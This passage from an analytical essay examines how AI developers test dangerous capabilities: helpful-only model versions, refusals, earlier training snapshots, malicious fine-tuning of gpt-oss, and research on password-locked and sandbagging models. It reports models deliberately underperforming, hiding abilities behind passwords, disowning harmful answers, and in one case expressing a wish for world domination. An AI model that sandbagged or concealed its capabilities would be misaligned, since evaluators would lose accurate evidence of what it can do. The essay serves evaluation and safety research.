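| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Mutations in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two of the tests and slightly worse on the third, and neither version came near the warning level on any of them. Refusals therefore seem to have had little to do with the low scores. The two sets of scores together are stronger evidence than either would have been alone, but the tests are stand-ins for dangerous work, and OpenAI describes its warning levels as preliminary. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it made the helpful-only version or how often that version still refused. For a fourth test, on packaging a virus used in gene therapy, it gives one score of 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600,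 but doesn't make clear which version got that score.

OpenAI says that all its capability results "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". Its "conservative upper bound", which counts refusals as successes, is therefore an upper bound only on how the model would have scored in those tests, run in the same way, if it had not refused.

### Tests for which OpenAI names no version

OpenAI does not say which version of GPT-6 Astra it used for its hacking tests, or how often the model refused. Refusals could have made the model look less capable than it is, but the omission matters little here because OpenAI still concluded that the model had reached the Critical level, the highest in its framework. In one exercise, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts later found that the build it had attacked lacked some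 of the browser's normal protections, and the model then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had not reached the High level for AI self-improvement, but again did not say which version it tested. The tests included finding bugs in research code, where the model solved 78.05% of the problems, and speeding up the training of a small language model. A released model is unlikely to refuse such work, so a helpful-only version would probably have scored about the same. Not naming the version would be more serious in a reassuring report about biological weapons.

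### OpenAI's earlier labels

OpenAI labelled many of its results "pre-mitigation" or "post-mitigation" in its system cards for o1, from late 2024, and deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, from February 2025.

OpenAI said in the deep research card that the pre-mitigation model existed only for research. It had different post-training (the stages after pretraining) from the launched models and lacked their additional safety training. The two versions therefore differed in more than their refusals, so a gap between their scores could have had other causes.

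The GPT-6 Astra card uses the term "helpful-only", which is clearer because it describes how the version behaves. Some of the practice is older than that card. OpenAI says that counting refusals as successes is consistent with its previous cards, and it quotes a SecureBio result for a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it uses for comparison throughout.

### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

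In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index*. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four were xAI, Meta and two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The institute assessed elicitation separately from whether companies had tested at all. A company can run many tests and still learn little about the worst case if the model refuses in most of them.

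Google was one of the three companies that the institute credited with substantive testing, but four months earlier the survey by Bowen and colleagues had found dangerous-capability results only for the released version of Google's Gemini 1.5. The survey had found even less information from Meta and DeepSeek.

These findings are more than a year old and are poor evidence of what the same companies do now. Even in 2025, they showed only that a company had given the public no evidence of testing a version without refusals. The company may have run such tests and kept the results to itself or shared them only with a government. Outsiders could run these tests themselves on the models whose weights Meta and DeepSeek published.

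### The statements side by side

The table lists what each developer stated and left out. The rows for Google, Meta and DeepSeek rely on Bowen and colleagues' survey and describe models from 2024. xAI is not in the table because the survey's findings on model versions did not cover it.

| Developer | Document | Version tested | Domain | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 card, September 2026, executive summary | Helpful-only | Influence campaigns | The version used for biology and hacking |
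| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 card, September 2026 | Helpful-only | Expert testing on weapons, several automated tests on known weapons, influence campaigns | Which automated scores came from this version, and its refusal rate |
| Anthropic | Same card | Final model, with classifiers off for hacking | Hacking, automated tests on novel weapons | How often the model refused in several of the tests |
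| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026 | A model that refuses, with refusals counted as successes | Known biological threats | How well the model would have done on the questions it refused |
| OpenAI | Same card | Helpful-only, with GPT-6 Astra's scores alongside for some tests | Novel biological threats | How OpenAI made the helpful-only version, and its refusal rate |
| OpenAI | Same card | Not named | Hacking, AI self-improvement | The version and its refusal rate |
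| Google | Gemini 1.5 report | Released model | Dangerous capabilities | The refusal rate |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 report | Unclear | Help for malicious actors, hacking | Whether the tests came before or after mitigations |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 model card | None reported | None reported | Whether DeepSeek ran any safety tests |

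## Does a helpful-only version show what the released model could do?

A helpful-only version doesn't show exactly what the released model could do. The developer may have made it from an earlier snapshot, before the model gained some of its later abilities. It may also comply with a request without doing the task as well as it can. Either problem would make its scores too low, which is a worse error than making them too high when the test is meant to rule out a danger.

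### Tests on an earlier snapshot

Anthropic ran some of its tests of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on a helpful-only version from before the end of training. Experts tried to plan attacks with this version, and Anthropic also used it for automated tests on known biological weapons and for a biological uplift trial, which measures how much a model improves people's work on a dangerous task. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic says it "did not directly compare performance" between this version and the final model, but expects their dangerous capabilities to have been broadly similar.

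That expectation may well be right. The two versions presumably had the same pretraining, when a model learns much of its factual knowledge. But models can improve a lot in later training, especially at following complicated instructions and using tools, and planning an attack over many steps draws on both skills.

In its summary of catastrophic risks for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions only the final snapshot, but in the biology section it also mentions an earlier one. The biology section is probably accurate, because it fits the card's general rule that tests used the final snapshot "unless otherwise specified". The sentence in the summary also appears word for word at the start of a section on honesty tests, so it looks like a standard line that nobody adjusted. Still, someone who read only the summary would believe that Anthropic had run every weapons test on the finished model.

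The use of earlier snapshots also makes some results hard to interpret. Biologists who had red-teamed both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equal or worse, although Anthropic judged it modestly more capable. The newer model may be no better at this kind of work, or the ratings may partly reflect how good each snapshot was, since the testers generally used helpful-only snapshots of both models.

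OpenAI had a more serious mismatch in December 2024, when it released its reasoning model o1. In the system card, o1 often scored below its preview version. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had tested dangerous capabilities on an earlier checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well", and that the released model was better than the preview in every meaningful way. Mowshowitz collected these posts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024). He objected that OpenAI had published results for a substantially weaker model under o1's name, and said that the company gave no substantive answer when he asked which results applied to the released version.

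Roon's defence was that these tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off what it can do. But a weaker snapshot is least suitable for that purpose. Using one probably did little harm in this case. Mowshowitz suspected that o1 deserved a Medium rating in more areas than OpenAI had given it, but he would have been surprised if it had reached High.

Testing an earlier snapshot is mainly a problem when the results are reassuring. Anthropic already treats both Mythos models as able to help with known weapons, so testing a better snapshot would not have changed that decision. Its conclusion that they fall short of the threshold for novel weapons is less secure. Anthropic called the judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models, so a few abilities missing from the snapshot could affect it.

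### How to compare two versions

A developer can check how well two versions match by comparing their scores on harmless questions, but small differences can easily be luck.

Suppose the helpful-only version answers 62% of 200 questions correctly and the released model answers 66%. If each version had its own random set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 200) ≈ 0.048

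The 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference) runs from about −5 to +13 percentage points, so the released model could be anywhere from slightly worse than the helpful-only version to much better.

Using the same questions for both versions narrows this interval. Some questions are easy for both versions and some are too hard for both, and these reveal nothing about the difference between them. With separate sets, one version might also happen to get more of the easy questions. With a shared set, that can't happen, and only the questions on which exactly one version is right affect the comparison. Let b be the number that only the released model gets right, c the number that only the helpful-only version gets right, and n the total. The standard error is then

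√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the example, the released model gives 132 correct answers and the helpful-only version 124, so b − c is 8. The width of the interval depends on how often the two versions disagree.

| Questions on which exactly one version is right | 95% interval for the released model's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 92 (about what to expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated) | −5 to +13 |
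| 40 | −2 to +10 |
| 20 | 0 to +8 |

Two versions of the same model should agree on most questions, so the lower rows are more realistic. Researchers already use paired comparisons like this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some models to hide their abilities. To confirm that a model was hiding something, they required its score to rise by at least ten points when they unlocked it, and they checked the gain with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two results differ.

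A small test will often miss a real gap, so failing to find a significant difference does not show that two versions are equally capable. The developer should decide in advance how large a gap it can tolerate and run enough questions for the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. If the two versions' results differ on a tenth of the questions, about 430 shared questions give an interval of plus or minus three percentage points. With separate sets of questions, each version would need nearly 2,000.

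Developers also need to test both versions under identical conditions. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order although neither model had changed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and a similar gap between a helpful-only version and a released model would be just as hard to interpret.

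The harmless questions should require the same skills as the dangerous task. A general-knowledge quiz might not reveal the weakness that Roon described in the o1 checkpoint. To check a snapshot used in weapons-planning tests, a developer could give both versions long, legitimate laboratory projects that involve searching the literature, correcting a failed procedure and keeping track of many constraints.

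If the scores differ, the cause could be the later training that the early snapshot missed or damage from the training that removed its refusals. Testing the same snapshot with its refusals intact would help to separate these. If that version does better than the helpful-only one on harmless work, removing the refusals probably did some damage. If it does worse than the released model, the later training probably helped.

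### Refusals that remain

Even a helpful-only version made from the final snapshot may not comply with everything. In 2026, researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, studied the side effects of making models helpful-only. They tested non-public helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested two modified versions of the open-weight Qwen models, Jinx 32B and an "abliterated" version whose weights had been edited directly to suppress refusals.

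Most of the five complied with almost everything in StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. But helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused, there and in several other tests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. So a company could truthfully say that it tested a helpful-only version even if that version refused many of the requests in the test.

Leaving out refusal training does not reliably prevent refusals. The researchers also took open-weight models that had only been pretrained and taught them to follow instructions with just harmless maths problems. Some of these models still often refused harmful requests. One possible reason is that recent pretraining data contains a lot of text by and about AI assistants that refuse.

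Anthropic has found traces of the same reluctance in its own tests. For Mythos 5, it used another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to check 2,440 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals, deliberate mistakes, low helpfulness, and any sign that the tested model had considered these. Of those transcripts, 1,700 came from the helpful-only version's automated tests on biological weapons. Nine transcripts scored high enough for a researcher to check by hand, and eight of those were from the helpful-only version.

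In six of the eight, the model considered refusing and then decided to make a proper effort. The other two came from a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past the safety screening at companies that synthesise it. In those two, the model's written reasoning showed that it meant not to try too hard to evade the screening, because it was worried about harm. Anthropic called this concerning. It would be good behaviour in a released model, but a helpful-only version is supposed to do its best.

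Open refusals are easier to correct for than half-hearted answers, because the refusal rate limits how much refusals can have lowered the score. Half-hearted answers look the same as failures from lack of ability, so evaluators can't use a similar count to limit their effect.

### Complying without doing the task well

A model can stop refusing without giving more useful answers, as the abliterated Qwen model shows. The original model is trained not to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. When the researchers asked it such questions, it refused 21% of the time and gave the party's line 72.5% of the time. The abliterated version never refused, but it gave the party's line 96.5% of the time.

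Political censorship is a special case, because developers don't usually train models to give false answers about biology. But a similar gap appeared when the researchers tested for sandbagging. They gave models simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with an assigned goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary version, which often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it. The helpful-only version reasoned that the assigned goal came before accuracy.

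Helpful-only Opus 4.5 seems to have been following its instructions too faithfully. The result doesn't mean that it would sandbag in a biology test, where nobody gives it a reason to score badly, and the other four helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less. But it shows that removing refusals can leave a model more willing to underperform, so a developer has to check for both refusals and sandbagging.

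Most of the five models also went along with users who expressed delusions. Training a model to comply may make it less likely to object to a bad plan, which could affect tests of dangerous capabilities because a good research partner points out when a plan will not work. This might explain why Anthropic suspected that over-optimistic planning was worse in helpful-only Mythos 5.1 than in the final model, though neither Anthropic nor the MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers have established that this is the cause.

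Some helpful-only models change in ways that have little to do with the tasks. Jinx suggested crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help people better. Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often disowned their harmful answers when asked about them afterwards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem in OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o, which scored 7% on OpenAI's measure of misalignment before any further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on harmless data written by people, or on artificial examples of cheating at tasks, sometimes tripled that score.

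Such changes do not necessarily lower a capability score, but they make a helpful-only version a poor guide to how the released model will behave. The GPT-4o result is a warning for developers who fine-tune a helpful-only version for a dangerous domain.

To find the source of the problems, the MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers made their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They began with plain anti-refusal training and added maths problems to preserve the models' general abilities. These models showed many of the same faults, including some misalignment, frequent regret and a tendency to flatter users. Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data did not produce serious misalignment, so the anti-refusal data seems to have been responsible.

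They then tried character training. They wrote a document describing a consistent helpful-only assistant and trained the models on questions about it and, in some versions, on invented documents based on it. The models still complied with harmful requests, but they were less misaligned, rarely disowned their answers, and refused when a system prompt told them to. The Qwen versions also censored less.

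The repair was incomplete, as models trained this way still often went along with delusions. Those trained on the invented documents sandbagged more than the ordinary models, and occasionally did so even when nobody had given them a conflicting goal. That is a bad trade for capability testing, because sandbagging makes the score unreliable, while a model that expresses regret about its answers can still give good ones.

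It therefore helps to know how a developer made its helpful-only version, but system cards give little detail. Anthropic describes its variants as having harmlessness safeguards "trained away". That sounds more like anti-refusal training than a snapshot that never learned to refuse, but the phrase is too brief to be sure.

### Why Anthropic stands by its results

Anthropic acknowledges that the reluctance it found in helpful-only Mythos 5 adds some uncertainty to its conclusions about biological weapons. It gives three reasons for thinking the effect was small.

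One is that in the cases Anthropic saw, the model's doubts did not seem to lead to refusals or noticeably worse work. Even in the two DNA transcripts, Anthropic thinks the designs may have been no less useful than usual, because designs that better evade screening tend to be harder to assemble, and models make the same compromise when they are only trying to complete the task. This is plausible but difficult to confirm without knowing how well the same model would have done if it had tried its hardest.

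Anthropic also argues that experts would have noticed and overcome any hesitation in the helpful-only version because it readily described the limitations of its own work. That should be true when a model's answers state that it is holding back, but experts are less likely to notice ideas that the answers leave out. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace rare experts partly because it seldom produced anything new, and a model that withheld its best ideas would give the same impression.

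The most convincing reason is that several of the most important tests were on harmless subjects, such as protecting crops from disease, so there was nothing for a model to refuse. Anthropic ran the automated tests relevant to novel weapons on the final version of each model, which also avoids the problem of testing earlier snapshots.

Even a helpful-only model can underperform on such tests if it has too few resources. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, examines an RNA sequence design task. Anthropic gave the model a million tokens, which cost $50 at the public price for Fable 5.1, while the people it was compared with could spend two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and suggest giving the model more computation or showing how its score changes as the budget grows.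 They still agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic also checked for wider changes in behaviour by putting both the helpful-only and the final version of Mythos 5 through about 1,450 automated investigations, in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour. The helpful-only version rarely did anything harmful on its own initiative. Its largest differences from the final version were that it seemed less content and often said an AI should not help with a request, then helped anyway. This resembles the regret seen in other helpful-only models. These results are some evidence against a hidden motive for sandbagging, although the investigations were a lightweight version of Anthropic's usual audit.

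A similar check on Mythos 5.1 raised no concerns about sandbagging, but it included only 500 helpful-only transcripts. If transcripts showing reluctance were as common as the eight in 1,700 for Mythos 5, a sample of 500 would contain two or three on average, and about one sample in ten would contain none. The check therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.1 was any less reluctant than Mythos 5.

These checks also depend on the model revealing its reluctance in what it writes. That is probably a fair assumption for current models, which tend to reason at length before they act. Taylor and colleagues tested what happens when a model doesn't reveal its reluctance.

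### Recovering abilities that a model holds back

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It trained some to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave others odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three.

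The team did slightly better once it could train the models, getting two out of five correct. More importantly for capability testing, training on a single correct answer from the test restored every sandbagging model's full performance, which prompting did not reliably do.

Anti-refusal training did not work either, which is a serious limitation for helpful-only testing. It probably failed because a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer has not refused, so the training has nothing to correct. Taylor and colleagues warn that such training might even teach a model that can no longer refuse openly to underperform instead.

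The password method comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), and Hofstätter and colleagues also used it in 2025. When an attempt to elicit a hidden ability fails, researchers usually can't tell whether the attempt missed the ability or the model doesn't have it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well when they saw a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and compared the results with the model's score with the password to see how much they had missed.

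They tried this on coding, mathematics, finding faults in code, and multiple-choice questions. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a single letter gives a model much less to learn from than a complete solution. Training on one subject often recovered hidden performance on others, even when each had its own password.

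Taylor and colleagues found less of this transfer. Training a model on tasks where it already performed at full ability did not restore its performance on tasks where it was sandbagging. The two results are compatible, because Greenblatt and colleagues trained on subjects where the model was sandbagging. It is therefore safer for developers to train on examples from the dangerous-capability test itself, since training on harmless tasks may leave the ability hidden.

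When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model's performance rose above Llama 7B's level but often stayed far below what the locked model could do, and more examples did not close the gap. They point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to bring out its abilities in hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

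A developer without good demonstrations can use reinforcement learning if it can tell good answers from bad ones. The model tries many problems, and training reinforces its successes. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in finding faults in code. It worked less well in mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak one, because the model rarely produced a correct answer to reinforce.

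Both conditions are hard to meet for the most dangerous tasks. Nobody should have expert demonstrations of how to build a novel weapon, and the only conclusive way to grade a plan for one would be to carry it out. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) therefore studied what happens when the supervisor is much weaker than the model. They trained models to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They then fine-tuned each model on the weak supervisor's own answers, which disrupted the sandbagging, and used reinforcement learning to improve its answers further. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, the combination recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance, even when the supervisor was a small Llama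 model.

Neither step was reliable alone. Reinforcement learning without the demonstrations almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. Even the combination can fail if the model can tell training from deployment, according to the paper's abstract on the MATS website, because the model can do well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. This could be a problem for biology tests, since helpful-only Mythos 5 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like an evaluation.

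All these experiments used models that researchers had trained to underperform, and such models may be easier to unlock than ones that came to underperform without being trained to. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence of this in a small artificial task. Models that had learned to hide their ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned to hide it later. An ability that a model has never had much reason to use might also be harder to bring out than one that researchers had just trained into it and then locked.

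Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test itself for now, as a precaution. They caution that a higher score afterwards does not prove the model had been sandbagging, because training sometimes improved the honest models too. This is a serious drawback for someone trying to catch a deceptive model, but it matters much less for a developer estimating the worst case, since an attacker who had the weights could train the model on similar examples.

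## Have developers also trained models to be as dangerous as possible?

At least one developer, OpenAI, has done this. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained private copies of the larger one to do as well as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes this "malicious fine-tuning". The training improved the model's performance substantially in biology and hardly at all in hacking, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the High level of its framework in either.

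### How adding skill differs from removing refusals

Anti-refusal training gets a model to attempt more of a test's questions, while training on the dangerous subject can help it answer more of them correctly. If a helpful-only version already attempts every question and gets 60% right, more anti-refusal training won't raise its score, but practice on similar problems might.

Many people can train a model to stop refusing, and "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already public. Making a model better at virology is harder because it takes expert examples, a way to grade answers and experience in training models. Testing a helpful-only model therefore estimates what a fairly ordinary attacker with the weights could get from it, while testing a version fine-tuned for the subject estimates what a skilled and well-funded group could get.

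Wallace and colleagues point out that people who mean no harm could also add the extra skill, as a by-product of fine-tuning a model for general science or defensive security work. For example, a biotechnology company might save an attacker some of the work by training an open-weight model on its own laboratory procedures and publishing the fine-tuned model.

Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the dangerous task can also restore abilities that a sandbagging model is hiding, which anti-refusal training failed to do.

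### OpenAI's promise to fine-tune

OpenAI committed to such tests in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. It said it would test base models and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". OpenAI reasoned that fine-tuning might bring out a model's abilities in one area better than general methods, and it wanted to test the worst case it knew of.

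The framework covered four areas: hacking, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI planned to run the tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. Taken literally, the promise could mean paying for several specially trained versions of a model, several times over.

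Steven Adler, who according to his Lawfare author page previously led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, doubted that the company was training models to be as dangerous as possible for its safety tests. Adler (2025), in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, argued that companies underestimate their models' risks if they never test versions trained for a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and its public reports did not make clear that it was following through. Adler praised the commitment and wanted every leading company to adopt it, or at least to make smaller improvements.

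Press reports supported these doubts. The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had run the specialised tests only on older, less capable models. In its safety report for the reasoning model o3-mini, OpenAI said GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. This evidence comes from what OpenAI published and what people told a newspaper, so it does not rule out unpublished tests.

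Other companies sometimes did this kind of training without promising it, as Anthropic had with Claude 3.

In the comments on Adler's essay, one reader recalled working on early dangerous-capability tests in 2022 and warning colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. That seems too strong, because testing a helpful-only model still gives a better lower bound on capabilities than testing a model that refuses. Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, partly because people keep building better software around it. Adler largely agreed but said that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test even those.

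In April 2025 OpenAI narrowed its commitment. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says tests should approximate what the expected attacker could get out of a model. The section on testing methods mentions fine-tuning only as an example of fitting tests to the attacker's access, for use "if the weights will be released". OpenAI can still fine-tune a closed model for testing, but this wording doesn't oblige it to.

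The change is partly reasonable, because someone who can only send messages to a closed model cannot retrain it, and a fine-tuned model's score would exaggerate what that person could do. OpenAI also says that letting customers fine-tune a model can require a new assessment.

However, the narrower commitment doesn't account for what a thief could do with a stolen model. OpenAI relies on security to prevent theft of its weights, and a model that reaches High must have stronger security than one that doesn't. Suppose the helpful-only version of a closed model falls just short of High but would reach it after fine-tuning. If OpenAI tests only that version, the model could get the weaker security, and a thief could steal it and do the fine-tuning.

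OpenAI has gone further than this wording requires in at least one case. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the material the company gave to outside reviewers, including benchmark results for a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a closed model. The mention is too brief to show how thorough the training was.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

A full study made most sense for an open-weight release, because once the weights are public, OpenAI can't withdraw them or add safeguards, and anyone can retrain the model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this a key flaw, because a determined attacker would modify the model.

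They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good facilities for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on a dangerous subject, and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. They assumed this attacker could do a lot of further training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That budget is generous for someone who only wants to adapt a model. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum. Lack of expertise is therefore a more convincing reason than lack of money to think that the attacker could not train a model from scratch.

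The researchers also had advantages that few attackers would have. They trained with the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models, and assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice would have.

OpenAI studied only biology and hacking. Its Preparedness Framework also covers AI self-improvement, but OpenAI thought gpt-oss was far from the High threshold in that area. It also thought a little more training was unlikely to bring the model much closer, since the original training had already included many software and research problems.

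### Removing the refusals

The researchers first made a helpful-only version by adding a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers reported results for this version separately so readers could see what the later training added.

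OpenAI says it has made helpful-only versions of other recent models in the same way, including ChatGPT agent, a product released in July 2025 that carries out tasks on a computer. Its card for GPT-6 Astra gives less detail about that model's helpful-only version. OpenAI may have used the same method for Astra, in which case the helpful-only version came from late in training and had most of the released model's abilities, but the card doesn't establish this.

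### Training for biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model further with reinforcement learning, this time using a web browser and problems from public and in-house collections. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers added training on that task. They also kept the anti-refusal training.

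The table compares the result with human experts and with a helpful-only version of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat (Gryphon Free Response) | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above |
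| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The released gpt-oss scored 0 on Gryphon Free Response because it always refused. After fine-tuning, the same model did better than the experts.

Gryphon was also the only one of the four tests on which the released model refused often. The other three cover harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, so the released model's scores on them were already a fair measure of its ability.

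Despite its extra training, the fine-tuned model scored below the median expert's 42% on the published protocols. It did better on the multiple-choice questions, where it scored above the 80th percentile of individual experts (63%) but below the 80% obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and extra biology training did not greatly increase the scores. This makes helpful-only results more credible as estimates of the worst case, provided that the testers give the model good tools.

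The researchers also tried using more computing power on each question by having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer. This did not raise the score on the multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge.

SecureBio ran four more automated biology tests with OpenAI. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. OpenAI reports that in a broader assessment, which included manual red teaming, SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave shallower answers.

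### Training for hacking

To train and test the model's hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to exploit a deliberately flawed program or decode something to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges that were high-school level, college level or unrated, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model had a command line with security tools and a browser, but the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

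The training made little difference. The model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the model still scored about three percentage points below o3.

The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes several connected steps. No model completed any of these without hints, even though OpenAI gave credit if one of 12 attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues write that the models had some success with hints, but OpenAI says in the model card that none succeeded with hints either. This disagreement doesn't affect the main result, which comes from attempts without hints.

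The training helped so little partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model also got little help from the browser. It didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. It already had a lot of general training in using tools, and the hacking practice did not fix these problems. A more competent model might benefit more from the same practice, so it is not safe to assume that hacking training will always add little.

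Other methods did no better. The researchers fine-tuned the model on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, and in a separate experiment had it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method raised the score by more than four points.

An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far this would help, the researchers fitted a curve to the percentage of challenges that the model solves at least once in k attempts:

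percentage solved = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for how much repeated attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is lower, each new attempt adds less, because the model tends to fail in the same way again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a 75% chance of at least one success takes about 13 independent attempts, or about 173 attempts if α is 0.5.

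The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to reach 75% on the professional challenges. That might be practical for someone searching public software for flaws on their own computers, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention. The estimate is rough because it extends a curve far beyond the handful of attempts the researchers measured.

### How well the conclusion holds up

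OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking. An important part of the case was that fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored lower than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

This argument is stronger for hacking, where all the models were far below OpenAI's High capability threshold, than for biology, where the margin was smaller. Fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's automated biology tests, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, which is still good evidence, but a modest improvement in the attacker's methods could matter more in biology than in hacking.

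Several limitations could have made the scores too low. The training datasets were fairly small and left out some skills. The hacking set, for instance, covered cryptography well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The software around the model was also simple, although earlier research had shown that dividing a task between several agents could improve results. Outside reviewers urged OpenAI to have the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best attempt. OpenAI declined because it expected only limited gains.

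An attacker might also teach gpt-oss the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data. Reinforcement learning is better at improving reasoning than at supplying missing knowledge. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology in its pretraining data. This suggests, though only indirectly, that restoring the filtered material would not bring a quick gain. The researchers still list further pretraining as a possible way to raise the scores.

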